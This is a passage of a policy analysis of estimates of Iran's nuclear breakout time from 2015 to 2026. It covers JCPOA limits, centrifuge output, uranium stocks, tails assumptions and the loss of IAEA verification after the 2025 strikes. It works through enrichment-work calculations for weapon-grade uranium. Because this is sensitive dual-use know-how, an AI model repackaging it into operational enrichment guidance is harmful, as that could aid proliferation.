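A breakout time of exactly twelve months requires 0.77 SWU per machine for the smaller target and 0.87 for the larger one. "About a year" is therefore a fair description, but the formula alone does not support the "at least a year" that the White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* promised in April 2015.

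Neither the cut in centrifuges nor the cut in uranium would have been enough alone. Iran would have needed 4.7 months to produce 25 kg with 5,060 centrifuges and its old stock of 3.5% enriched uranium, or 2.9 months with the 300 kg cap and all of its roughly 18,000 IR-1 centrifuges. With both limits, it would need 10.2 months, because the cap more than doubles the enrichment work required and the centrifuge limit cuts yearly output by more than two-thirds.

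Simulations of real cascades again give longer times than the ideal formula. Albright's (2015) written testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, gave a mean breakout time of 12 to 14 months and a minimum of 11 to 12 for about 6,000 IR-1s and 300 kg of 3.5% gas. The formula gives 8.6 months for nearly the same case (6,104 machines at 0.9 SWU). On this evidence, losses in real cascades add at least three months, which brings the breakout time under the deal's limits up to a full year. Lincy and Milhollin also put the breakout time under the deal at one year.

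### What was public about the official method

The US government used physical tests as well as a formula. Over more than a decade, it had spent millions of dollars on replicas of Iran's enrichment plants, the Los Angeles Times reported, using American-built equipment and centrifuges that Libya gave up after 2003. Technicians at an undisclosed site used the replicas to test how much different restrictions would slow Iran down. A test cascade, like the one in the 2015 *New York Times* report that the Arms Control Association cites, can show how an IR-1 performs when skilled operators push it, but not how well Iran's own operators would do in a hurry. An IR-1's performance under skilled operators is hard to learn from IAEA data, because those data average over broken machines and idle periods.

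Officials would not comment on the replicas, and the government never published its calculation. The closest it came was Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz's *Testimony before the Senate Foreign Affairs Committee* (Moniz, 2015). Moniz named nine laboratories and sites that had supported the negotiators. He described the limits on uranium, centrifuges, research and Fordow, and told senators that together they established the one-year timeline. He did not give the output per centrifuge, the uranium needed per weapon, the tails assay or the set-up time.

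Some of these assumptions became known secondhand. Heinonen and Henderson, citing Albright's institute, wrote that Washington assumed an IR-1 produced 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year, while Tehran assumed 0.66. Iran had an interest in the lower figure, which would have allowed it about 6,700 machines instead of 4,900 under a one-year breakout time and the 300 kg cap.

The American assumption was probably cautious. From past performance, Albright expected about 5,000 IR-1s to make roughly 100 kg of 3.67% gas a month. That is about 0.75 SWU per machine a year with tails of 0.3%, and less with richer tails. Gary Samore, President Obama's former top arms control adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the administration was in a strong position to defend its one-year figure, but that all such calculations rest on assumptions that other well-informed people could challenge. Several such people challenged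 the assumptions that summer.

### SWU of uranium or of uranium hexafluoride

Separative work is measured in kilograms, so the figure depends on which material's mass is used. Most analysts use the mass of the uranium, but some sources use the mass of the uranium hexafluoride gas. The gas is about two-thirds uranium by mass, so a centrifuge rated at 1 SWU by uranium mass would be rated at about 1.5 SWU by gas mass for the same performance.

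Heinonen and Henderson raised this because of a remark by Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization. In August 2014, Salehi said that IR-1s had a nominal output of over 3 SWU but yielded less than 2 in practice. They presumed that he meant SWU by gas mass, converted his 2 to 1.3 by uranium mass, and concluded that breakout under the April framework could take seven or eight months instead of a year. The formula gives similar times, 7.1 months for 25 kg and 8.1 for 27.8 kg. If Salehi had meant uranium mass, 2 SWU per machine would give only 4.6 months for 25 kg. Confusing the two units changes the estimate by a larger factor than choosing between the disputed IR-1 outputs of 0.75 and 1 SWU.

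Their conversion is reasonable, but 1.3 is a weak basis for an estimate. Salehi said *less than* 2, so 1.3 is a ceiling, and the IAEA data they cite show IR-1s only occasionally reaching 1 SWU or slightly better. Their proposal to cap Iran's installed capacity at 5,000 SWU a year was better founded, since a count of machines is a poor measure of capacity unless the parties agree on each machine's output. The final text still counted machines, but it also called for the parties to agree, before the deal took effect, on a procedure for measuring the performance of the IR-1, IR-2m and IR-4.

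### Leftover uranium

Heinonen and Henderson also objected that Iran was keeping large stocks of low-enriched uranium that it had promised to convert into less contentious forms. In April 2015 it was still undecided what would happen to those stocks. Deputy Secretary of State Tony Blinken said in an interview excerpted by The Iran Primer that Iran might ship the excess abroad or dilute it. The July text required Iran to do one or the other, and it counted most other chemical forms of the uranium toward the 300 kg limit. Some reactor fuel could be exempt if a technical group agreed that Iran could not readily turn it back into gas. Albright wanted Washington to rule out nearly all such exemptions in advance.

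Keeping to the cap would take constant effort, because Iran's permitted machines could produce a third of the permitted stock every month. Under the formula, every 100 kg above the cap shortens breakout by about 25 days. Albright's own estimates were roughly similar. A few hundred extra kilograms would shorten breakout by a few to several months, and more than about 1,200 kg could bring it below six months.

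The near-20% uranium was more dangerous per kilogram. Iran no longer held it as gas, but still had about 125 kg in scrap and waste and 45 kg in powder, measured as uranium. Together these exceeded the 114 kg required, under the ideal formula, to produce 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium. If Iran had recovered enough of the material and converted it back to gas, 5,060 machines could have finished the enrichment in about five weeks. In June, Albright's institute rightly complained that the White House summary of the April framework left this material out. The final July text addressed it, and Albright thought it did so adequately, provided that most of the material left Iran before sanctions were lifted.

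### Putting the stored machines back

Albright's more serious objection was about the centrifuges in storage. The deal required Iran to remove about 1,000 IR-2ms from the main plant at Natanz, along with much of their pipework, but not to destroy them. Some of the equipment that feeds gas into the cascades and withdraws it would stay in place. In a breakout, Iran would presumably expel the inspectors and start reinstalling machines on the first day.

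Albright assumed that Iran could reinstall two cascades a month, starting with the IR-2ms, and that each IR-2m would deliver about 4 SWU a year. He estimated that breakout would then take six to seven months, or nine to ten if Iran reinstalled only IR-1s. The simple formula gives a similar pattern. With two cascades coming into service each month, its estimate for 25 kg falls from 10.2 months to about 8 if they are all IR-1s, and to about 6 if Iran installs its six IR-2m cascades first.

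According to Albright, Moniz had told the same committee that Iran would need two to three years to reinstall all its dismantled equipment. Albright pointed out that this corresponds to an average of two to more than three cascades a month, which is at least as fast as he had assumed. Iran could nearly double its enrichment capacity within three months by reinstalling only six cascades of its best machines, so the order of installation matters much more than when Iran finishes.

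The US estimate had left out the IR-2ms. Albright and Burkhard wrote in 2020 that senior Energy Department officials had privately told one of the two analysts so, and they complained that supporters of the deal had not wanted to discuss it in public. Their newer calculator gave a breakout time of 12.4 months if Iran reinstalled only IR-1s, and seven to eight months if it reinstalled the IR-2ms too. The official assumption was defensible in 2015, when Iran had run only one IR-2m cascade in its pilot plant and none in the main plant. But Iran had strong reason to use its best machines in a breakout, and when it began to breach the deal's limits in 2019, it soon put an IR-2m cascade back into the pilot plant.

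The institute's own estimates also had limited precision. For reinstalled IR-1s, it estimated nine to ten months in 2015 and 12.4 months in 2020, and the difference came largely from a change in its method. Given the uncertainties, Albright did not consider a drop from twelve months to nine or ten very significant. He did consider a drop to six or seven months significant, because it would remove almost half of the time the deal was supposed to provide.

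### How each side used the number

The deal's supporters presented the twelve-month breakout time as proof that the deal worked. Moniz and Secretary of State John Kerry compared it with the existing two to three months, and Kerry argued that any violation would be detected quickly, while every response was still available. The Iran Primer's *Kerry, Moniz Testify on Iran Deal* also reports a doubt from Senator Bob Corker, the committee's Republican chairman, who argued that Iran could declare the deal over and resume its program if Washington reimposed sanctions. A long breakout time is less useful if other governments hesitate to respond for fear of triggering the breakout themselves.

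Most critics accepted the twelve-month breakout time but objected to how long it would last. Albright, who took no position on whether Congress should approve the deal, reported from conversations with negotiators that breakout time would fall to about six months by the thirteenth year. With the 300 kg cap still in force, a six-month breakout requires about 7,800 SWU a year, which fewer than 2,000 centrifuges with the IR-2m's assumed output could supply. After the fifteenth year, the caps on stock and enrichment level would also lapse, and he expected breakout time to shrink to a few days once Iran had enough near-20% uranium and advanced centrifuges. Kerry replied that if Congress rejected the deal, year fifteen would start the next day. This was a strong argument against having no deal, but it didn't include a plan for year fifteen.

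Other specialists doubted that the number deserved so much attention. According to NTI's *Visualizing Centrifuge Limits Under Iran Deal*, many thought the scenario too artificial because Iran was unlikely to start a crisis in a plant that inspectors were watching. The one-year figure was also never part of the agreement, according to CSIS's *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*. Iran had accepted limits on centrifuges, uranium and research. If better evidence had later shown that those limits meant a breakout time of only seven months, the U.S. estimate would have been wrong, but Iran would still have been in full compliance.

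## 2019 to June 2025: how the growing uranium stock shortened the estimate

Iran was keeping to the deal's limits when President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018. It began to exceed them in July 2019, first by letting its stock of enriched uranium pass the 300 kg cap and then by enriching to 4.5%. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) lists the later steps, which included running advanced centrifuges in the main plant at Natanz from November 2020 and enriching to 20% from January 2021 and to 60% from April 2021. In six years the US estimate of breakout time fell from about a year to less than a week.

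American officials usually gave their estimates in a sentence or two, without stating their assumptions. In December 2021 a senior official would only call the breakout time "unacceptably short", according to The Algemeiner's *US Sees Iran Nuclear Breakout Time as ‘Really Short’* (2021). In March 2022 a State Department official put it at as little as one week, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). On 26 April 2022 Secretary of State Antony Blinken gave senators a figure that Jen Psaki relayed as "just a few weeks or less" in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2022). A month later the US envoy for Iran put it at "roughly a few weeks" in written testimony to the same senators (Malley (2022), *The JCPOA Negotiations and United States’ Policy on Iran Moving Forward*).

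Officials then gave more exact estimates. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's top policy official, told a House committee in February 2023 that Iran would need "about 12 days", Good Morning America reported. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said 10 to 15 days in March, according to an earlier Congressional Research Service paper. Blinken said "probably one or two weeks" in July 2024, according to ABC News' *US says Iran moving forward on a key aspect*. In May 2025, a month before the strikes, the Defense Intelligence Agency's *2025 Annual Threat Assessment* estimated "probably less than one week".

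Most of the outside estimates came from Albright's institute, which revised them after the IAEA's quarterly reports. The table shows both series alongside Iran's stock, in kilograms of uranium, and its enrichment capacity. A dash means these sources give no figure.

| Date | 2–5% (kg) | 20% (kg) | 60% (kg) | SWU a year | Official estimate | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 752 | 0 | 0 | About 4,800 | — | 3.8 months (3.1–4.6) |
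| June–August 2020 | 1,088 | 0 | 0 | — | 6 months (Israeli, leaked) | 3–6 months |
| August–December 2021 | 1,775 | 84 | 10 | — | "Unacceptably short" | 1 month |
| March–May 2022 | 1,056 | 238 | 43 | 12,572 | From 1 week to "a few weeks" | Zero |
| August–September 2022 | 714 | 332 | 56 | 16,586 | — | Zero, or a few weeks to reach 90% |
| February–March 2023 | — | — | — | — | 10–15 days | 12 days |
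| July–September 2024 | — | — | — | — | 1–2 weeks | About 1 week |
| May–June 2025 | 5,509 | 275 | 409 | About 47,200 | Probably less than 1 week | About 1 week for five weapons |

The capacity figures for 2022 come from *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2022). The 2025 figure comes from Lincy and Milhollin, who rate the IR-6, Iran's best centrifuge in regular use, much higher than the 2022 report does. With the 2022 report's rating, the 2025 total would be about 42,000 SWU a year.

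### The range in 2020

Albright and Burkhard intended their February 2020 estimate to be a realistic worst case, the shortest time consistent with what they knew about Iran's program. Their calculator adjusts the ideal formula to match the institute's earlier simulations. They used the centrifuges and uranium stocks listed in the latest IAEA report, left out uranium enriched to less than 2%, and assumed that Iran would reinstall its 1,000 stored IR-2m centrifuges within three months, along with some IR-1s.

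The range of 3.1 to 4.6 months came mostly from uncertainty about how enriched the stock was, because the IAEA had reported most of it only as enriched "up to" 4.5%. If the stock averaged 4.5% and Iran needed no set-up time, breakout would have taken 3.1 months. If it averaged 3.5%, Iran would have had slightly too little and would have had to start partly from natural uranium. With 20 days of set-up, breakout would then have taken 4.6 months. The headline figure of 3.8 months is the midpoint. Enrichment affects the estimate this much because, under the ideal formula, starting from 4.5% instead of 3.5% cuts the work needed for 25 kg by 16%, from 1,782 to 1,497 SWU.

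Production figures in the same study suggest that the longer estimate was closer. Iran had been making 114 kg of this uranium a month. With tails of 0.4%, that takes about 600 SWU a month if the product is at 4.5%, but the cascades at Natanz and Fordow could deliver only about 400. If the product averaged 3.5%, the formula gives 415 SWU, close to what the cascades could deliver. Albright and Burkhard offered other possible explanations for the gap, including uranium from the pilot plant and better-performing IR-1s, so the match doesn't prove that the longer estimate was closer.

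By August 2020 the Arms Control Association was citing a breakout time of three to six months. It attributed the range to the mixed stock and to uncertainty about how well the advanced centrifuges worked. Centrifuge performance could change an estimate substantially. In 2013 Albright's institute estimated that a hypothetical plant with 3,000 IR-2ms and enough 3.5% feed would need 4.5 months if each machine delivered 3 SWU a year, and 2.2 months if each delivered 5. The institute later used data from a working cascade to settle on about 3.6 SWU a year per machine.

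Analysts disagreed even more about the IR-6. Iran said each machine produced about 10 SWU a year. Lincy and Milhollin inferred at least 6.6 from the amount of feed that two IR-6 cascades at Fordow had to supply to other machines. Albright and colleagues lowered their figure to 3.6 in September 2022. Under Lincy and Milhollin's other assumptions, 3,000 IR-6s starting from natural uranium would make enough for one weapon in 1.6 months with Iran's figure and 4.4 months with Albright's.

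### After Iran began stockpiling 60% uranium

The same disagreement about the IR-6 changes the estimate by only two days if the feed is 60% uranium. Lincy and Milhollin calculate that one weapon's worth then takes 96 SWU, which 3,000 machines could deliver in 1.2 days at Iran's rating and 3.2 days at Albright's. The total number of centrifuges also lost importance. Making 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium from 60% feed takes 113 SWU under the ideal formula, or two and a half days of Iran's whole capacity in September 2022. By May 2025 that capacity had nearly tripled, which shortened the time to the first weapon by only about a day and a half.

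Iran would not have needed most of its centrifuges to break out. The Institute for Science and International Security's 12-day estimate of March 2023, quoted by The Washington Times (2023), assumed that Iran would use three cascades of advanced centrifuges and half of its 60% enriched uranium. The institute's *Analysis of August 2024 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2024) assumed four cascades and estimated about a week.

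The simple formula comes close to both figures. Iran had enough 60% uranium to accept tails of 20%, which cuts the work for 25 kg to 56 SWU. Three cascades of 170 machines, each machine producing 3.6 SWU a year, would finish that in 11 days, and four cascades would finish it in eight. Three cascades would have been about 5% of the nearly 9,900 machines Iran had enriching in August 2022. Switching off half of Iran's centrifuges but leaving it with its 60% uranium would therefore have gained almost no time.

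Returning to the old limits would not have fully restored the old breakout time, because Iran could ship its uranium abroad but would keep what its engineers had learned. State Department officials told the Congressional Research Service that if Iran went back to its obligations under the deal, breakout would take longer than it did at the time but still less than a year, because Iran had learned to run better machines. Eric Brewer, a former National Intelligence Council official, noted in 2021 that without this experience Iran would probably have used less efficient centrifuges in a breakout.

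### An estimate that stopped moving

Between March 2022 and May 2025, Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium grew from 33 kg to more than 400 kg and its enrichment capacity rose almost fourfold, but the official estimate only changed from "as little as one week" to "probably less than one week". The institute's headline figure rose from zero in September 2022 to 12 days in March 2023, because the institute treated 60% uranium as sufficient for a weapon only in the earlier estimate.

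The estimate had also fallen below the time that inspectors might need to detect a breakout. Heinonen had allowed up to two weeks for them to notice an open breakout, and by 2025 they no longer had daily access to Natanz and Fordow. Albright's institute warned with both its 12-day and one-week estimates that the IAEA might not detect such a breakout promptly if Iran delayed access. Outsiders calculated these estimates from reports that came out only about every three months.

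Malley told senators that the short breakout time limited the time available to warn and react. By 2023, inspections alone could no longer guarantee any time to do so, so a further drop in breakout time from twelve days to seven made little practical difference. The US government had to rely more on intelligence for warning. In August 2024, a spokesperson for the Director of National Intelligence said that American agencies could detect an Iranian effort to build a weapon.

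Estimates for later weapons remained informative for longer:

- In September 2021 Iran needed one month for the first weapon's worth, nearly three for the second and nearly five for the third, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021).
- A year later it could make enough for three in the first month and five within four months. A sixth would have taken several months more, because Iran would have used up its 5% uranium and had to start from natural.
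- By September 2024 Fordow alone could have produced enough for almost six in a month if Iran had moved all its 20% and 60% uranium there.
- In June 2025 General Michael Kurilla, who commanded US forces in the Middle East, testified that Iran could make enough for ten in three weeks, as CBS News reported.

The amount that Iran could produce in a month rose at least tenfold in less than four years. For a government worried about an arsenal, this measure was more useful than the time to the first weapon, but it received much less attention.

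### Intent and weaponization

The main criticism of breakout estimates is that they measure Iran's capability without showing whether it intended to build a bomb. The Arms Control Association noted in 2020 that breakout time had fallen sharply in a year while Iran's leaders seemed no closer to wanting a bomb. Iran had told the IAEA about each breach in advance, and most were reversible, which suggested that it was bargaining for sanctions relief. The Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iran "almost certainly is not producing nuclear weapons" in the same paragraph as its breakout estimate of less than a week.

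Listeners also confuse weapon-grade uranium with a finished weapon. At the April 2022 briefing, a reporter asked Psaki whether the White House was worried that Iran was two weeks from developing a nuclear weapon. Psaki answered yes and then quoted the breakout time. The White House explained the next day that the breakout time referred only to the weapon-grade uranium, according to Israel National News.

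The published estimates for building the weapon itself differ far more than those for the uranium. The table uses figures reported by the Congressional Research Service, the Arms Control Association, Albright and colleagues, and CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*.

| Who estimated it | Time | What counts as the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence, 2015 | 1 year | A device suitable for testing |
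| Israeli assessment, June 2020 (leaked) | About 2 years, including the uranium | A bomb |
| State Department official, April 2022 | About 1 year | A device suitable for testing |
| Albright and colleagues, September 2022 | Less than 6 months | An underground test or a crude weapon |
| Same | 1–2 years | A weapon on a ballistic missile |
| Milley, March 2023 | "Several months" | "An actual nuclear weapon" |
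| US intelligence, 2025 | At least 3 months | A deliverable weapon |
| Mossad, 2025 | 15 days | A crude device |

Much of the gap between 15 days and two years comes from the different definitions in the last column. CSIS attributes the 2025 disagreement between the American and Israeli services to this difference. Milley did not explain the assumptions behind "several months", so it is hard to tell whether the US assessment had really shortened since 2022.

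In 2015 US intelligence assumed that Iran could enrich uranium and prepare the rest of the weapon in parallel. Each would have taken about a year, so the first weapon would have too. By spring 2022 Iran could have enriched enough uranium for a weapon in as little as a week, but the State Department still estimated that the rest would take about a year. By the government's figures, breakout time had fallen by 98%, while the time to a first weapon had hardly changed.

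Albright and Burkhard reply that uranium is still the right thing to watch. Work on the other parts of a weapon would probably take place at secret sites, and outsiders might not learn of it until Iran tested a device. Lincy and Milhollin add that much of this work could be done on a laboratory scale. Enrichment at declared plants, by contrast, leaves a stock that inspectors can weigh and sample, which is a good reason to limit that stock. The fall in breakout time also mattered, even if the total time to a bomb had not changed, because the step that inspectors could see had become the shortest. None of this justifies quoting breakout time as the time to a bomb.

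The reply is weaker for plants inspectors don't know about. The US government long thought that Iran was more likely to make weapon-grade uranium at a covert site, yet it based its one-year estimate on declared sites. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service in 2021 that the measure had been useful for structuring the negotiations, explaining the deal and "selling it politically".

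The Arms Control Association had warned that focusing on breakout could make it seem necessary to stop Iran before it had enough material, and so help justify a military strike. Israel and then the United States attacked in June 2025, when breakout time was at its shortest. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) finds that Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew from 2023 to 2025, and that this capability failed to deter the attacks.

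Iran never made the dash, and according to Lincy and Milhollin no country ever has. In January 2023 inspectors found particles enriched to about 84% at Fordow, but the IAEA later verified that Iran had not accumulated any uranium above 60%. Analysts could check parts of their estimates against IAEA data, such as the size of the stock and the output of an IR-1, but they could not check how long Iran would take to prepare its cascades or how much would go wrong. By May 2025 the ideal formula gave less than one day, so those untested parts made up most of any estimate of several days.

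## After the 2025 strikes: estimates without a verified stock

Until June 2025, anyone estimating Iran's breakout time could take the size of its uranium stock from the latest IAEA report. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, the United States joined on 22 June, and the attacks ended on 24 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the bombing started and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw its inspectors. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

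The last estimate of the stock is for the day the bombing began. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) gives 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, 32.3 kg more than on 17 May. Iran also had 184.1 kg at up to 20% and 6,024.4 kg at up to 5%, all as hexafluoride gas. The agency based its estimate on Iran's declarations, the agency's inspections up to 12 June and an extrapolation from how the plants had been running. The extrapolation hardly affected the 60% figure, because inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

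So the figure was a very good estimate of Iran's stock on 13 June 2025, but it is not a count of what Iran has now. News reports often present it as current. Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) stated in June 2026 that Iran "maintains" a stockpile of 440.9 kg, although the same article quotes the agency as saying it has no information on the stock's current size, composition or whereabouts.

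### Seventeen months without inspections

Under IAEA guidelines, inspectors should verify highly enriched uranium every month. In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for returning to the damaged sites, but Iran ended the agreement in November. In early February 2026 the agency used satellite images to observe regular vehicle traffic at the Isfahan tunnel complex, where Iran had stored 20% and 60% enriched uranium. It asked for access but did not get it. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and verification stopped a second time.

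The agency believes about half of the 60% uranium was in the Isfahan tunnels, as Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters in May 2026. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) lists Fordow and two tunnel sites at or near Natanz as other places where some of the uranium may be buried. The institute also complains that the agency's written reports contain less about this than the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, has told journalists.

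On 1 September the IAEA again could not establish the size, composition or location of the stock, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Nine days later France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States complained in a joint statement, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), that Iran had provided no information about its declared facilities and material during the reporting period. Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant in June and September, but the plant runs on Russian fuel and has little bearing on breakout.

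Iran's position in the report of 13 November was that talks on inspections could not proceed while the US president was threatening further attacks (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). Three days later, a deputy foreign minister ruled out visits to the bombed sites until the war ended for good (Stephen N R, *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*). At the agency's board meeting on 19 November, the same four governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

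Iran also has an enrichment plant that no inspector has seen. It told the agency about the plant on 12 June 2025, and the agency planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. The agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials have said the country stopped enriching because of the damage at Natanz and Fordow. Nobody has produced verified evidence that enrichment continues, but the agency cannot confirm that it has stopped.

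### Fifteen days or four years

After the 2025 strikes, Iran Watch calculated several scenarios instead of a single estimate, and wrote that nobody could predict how long Iran would now need. It calculated the time to make fuel for five weapons at plants of different sizes, each with a mix of IR-2m, IR-4 and IR-6 centrifuges. The calculations use 20 kg of 90% enriched uranium per weapon, 4 SWU a year for each IR-2m or IR-4, and 6.6 SWU a year for each IR-6.

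| Feed | Feed needed (kg) | Work (SWU) | Days with 3,132 machines | Days with 1,566 machines | Days with two plants of 1,044 | Days with 1,044 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60% | 167 | 561 | 15 | 29 | 23 | 45 |
| Up to 5% | 2,136 | 5,987 | 153 | 305 | 237 | 473 |
| Natural | 22,425 | 19,464 | 496 | 992 | 768 | 1,535 |

The longest time, a little over four years, is about 100 times the shortest. On a logarithmic scale, the feed accounts for 76% of that range and the machines for 24%. Switching from 60% enriched uranium to natural uranium multiplies the enrichment work by 35, while moving from the largest plant to the smallest cuts capacity by a factor of 3.1. That factor is slightly more than three because the smallest plant has a lower share of IR-6s.

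If Iran lost its 60% uranium but kept its 5% uranium, the enrichment work would increase almost elevenfold. Losing the 5% uranium too would multiply the work by another 3.3. Most of the protection from the feed effect would therefore come from keeping Iran away from a few hundred kilograms of 60% uranium, a small part of its nine tonnes of enriched uranium gas.

Iran would need only part of its 60% uranium for this. On Iran Watch's assumptions, one weapon takes 33 kg, or 8% of the 13 June stock, and five take 167 kg, or 38%. The time is therefore the same across a wide range of surviving amounts. Iran Watch says of its own tables that Iran could fuel five weapons just as quickly with half the stock. The important unknown is whether Iran can get access to a modest share of the material, and an estimate of the total cannot show that.

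Like Iran Watch's earlier estimates, these times start only when the plant is ready, so they don't cover the whole period from a decision to having enough uranium for a bomb.

### Ten weapons or thirteen

The 440.9 kg is usually described as enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) attributes this to an IAEA yardstick, the significant quantity of 25 kg of uranium-235. At 60% enrichment, the stock contains 264.5 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities.

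Iran Watch's assumptions give 13 weapons from the same stock. (Its published total is 12 because it used the 408.6 kg that Iran had in May.) It assumes that each weapon needs 20 kg of 90% uranium, which contains 18 kg of uranium-235, 28% less than the IAEA's significant quantity. But it also assumes that the stock's average enrichment is 54%, which lowers the count from ten to nine when applied with the IAEA's significant quantity.

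The choice of target also affects the claim that half the stock would do. Five full significant quantities would require 232 kg of 54% feed, and half of the June stock is only 220 kg. Iran would then have enough for four weapons and would need some of its less enriched uranium for the fifth. With enough feed, the larger target also raises the time at the largest plant from 14 days to 20. (The formula gives 14.3 days for Iran Watch's own case, which its table rounds up to 15.)

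### Testing the tails assumption

Iran Watch used a calculator published by URENCO, a European enrichment company, and set the tails (the uranium left over after enrichment) at 0.3% uranium-235. That value is normal for making reactor fuel from natural uranium, but strange for a state trying to enrich quickly from 60% uranium, because most of the plant's work would go into extracting the last uranium-235 from the tails.

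The formulas from the first section reproduce Iran Watch's result for five weapons, which need 100 kg of product:

$$F = 100 \times \frac{0.900 - 0.003}{0.540 - 0.003} = 167.0 \text{ kg}$$

$$\text{SWU} = 100 \times 1.758 + 67.0 \times 5.771 - 167.0 \times 0.013 \approx 560$$

The tails term accounts for 387 of the 560 SWU. With tails of 20%, a case that Iran Watch does not calculate, the same formulas give

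$$F = 100 \times \frac{0.900 - 0.200}{0.540 - 0.200} = 205.9 \text{ kg}$$

$$\text{SWU} = 100 \times 1.758 + 105.9 \times 0.832 - 205.9 \times 0.013 \approx 261$$

The work falls by 53% and the feed rises by 23%. The next table adds an intermediate case and converts the work into days, using Iran Watch's capacity figure for each plant.

| Tails | Feed for five weapons (kg) | Work (SWU) | Days with 3,132 machines | Days with 1,044 machines | Weapons from 440.9 kg |
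|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 167 | 561 | 14 | 44 | 13 |
| 5% | 173 | 368 | 9 | 29 | 12 |
| 20% | 206 | 261 | 7 | 21 | 10 |

Raising the tails to 5% cuts the enrichment work by a third and uses only 4% more feed. Raising them to 20% saves more work but reduces the stock's yield from 13 weapons to ten. A government that wanted five weapons quickly would probably accept that.

Iran Watch calls its times theoretical minimums, but those for 60% feed are not, because a different tails assumption halves them. Real cascades perform worse than the ideal formula, which lengthens the time and makes the error matter less in practice. The assumption also matters much less for natural uranium feed, because tails can never be richer than the feed. A state without enriched uranium therefore cannot save time by leaving enriched tails.

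### Centrifuges nobody has counted

The strikes ended the IAEA's monitoring of Iran's uranium, but the agency had lost track of the country's centrifuges years earlier. Under the 2015 deal, inspectors continuously monitored the production of rotor tubes and bellows, two key centrifuge components. Iran ended this access in February 2021 and removed the agency's cameras and other monitoring equipment in June 2022. The IAEA has concluded that it will never be able to restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran made.

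Inspectors could still count the machines that Iran installed at its declared plants. Iran Watch used those counts to work out a minimum for production:

| Model | Installed or being installed, February 2021 | Installed, May 2025 | Increase | 10% of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR-2m | 690 | 7,060 | 6,370 | 637 |
| IR-4 | 300 | 4,321 | 4,021 | 402 |
| IR-6 | 302 | 3,256 | 2,954 | 295 |
| Total | 1,292 | 14,637 | 13,345 | 1,334 |

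If Iran made 10% more machines than it installed, it would have about 1,300 advanced centrifuges somewhere else. Iran Watch offers the 10% only as a hypothesis and gives no evidence for it. The number of spare machines could be zero or much higher than 1,300, and some of the extra machines Iran made may have replaced ones that broke.

The time estimate depends on this guess. At Iran Watch's ratings, 1,334 machines deliver about 6,100 SWU a year and could make fuel for five weapons from 60% uranium in 34 days, with tails of 0.3%. If the true share were 5%, the time would double to 67 days, and at 20% it would fall to 17 days. With no spare machines, Iran would have to repair old ones or build new ones before it could enrich anything. Estimates of China's AI chips also rely on inferred totals, so they have the same weakness.

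Some installed machines may also have survived. The IAEA counted more than 20,000 in 125 full-sized cascades before the attacks. Iran Watch estimates that 3,930 of the advanced ones were installed but not running, which made them less vulnerable to vibration and sudden loss of power. If Iran could salvage three-quarters of these, it would have enough for a plant about the size of Fordow. But according to CSIS, Grossi testified that it was "extremely unlikely" that any centrifuges at the three bombed plants had survived. A leaked assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency found some still intact. Nobody has published an inspection that resolves the disagreement.

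Bombing also hit places where Iran made and tested centrifuges, including a workshop at Karaj in 2025 and again in 2026. This should slow new production, but it gives no information about machines that Iran had already made and moved elsewhere.

### How far the strikes set Iran back

After the June strikes, President Trump spoke of "total obliteration", while the leaked Defense Intelligence Agency assessment found a setback of only months. The two claims do not necessarily conflict, because people used "setback" to mean different things, including damage to buildings, the loss of machines, breakout time and the time to a finished weapon.

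Damage was the easiest of these to see. Israeli officials described the aboveground facilities at Natanz as completely destroyed and the damage at Fordow as major, but were less sure about the underground halls. CSIS attributes part of the difference between the Israeli and American assessments to assumptions about what Iran would do next. Israeli analysts reportedly expected Iran to abandon the bombed plants and move to new ones, so they called the old sites non-operational. American analysts seemed to expect repairs, so it made sense to measure the delay in months. The leaked US assessment was also an early, low-confidence judgment.

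In September 2025, the Institute for Science and International Security concluded that the strikes had destroyed or disabled all of the nearly 22,000 centrifuges installed at Iran's three enrichment sites, leaving "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade uranium there, Iran International reported. This conclusion does not cover uncounted centrifuges or an enrichment plant elsewhere, so it cannot serve as an estimate of Iran's breakout time.

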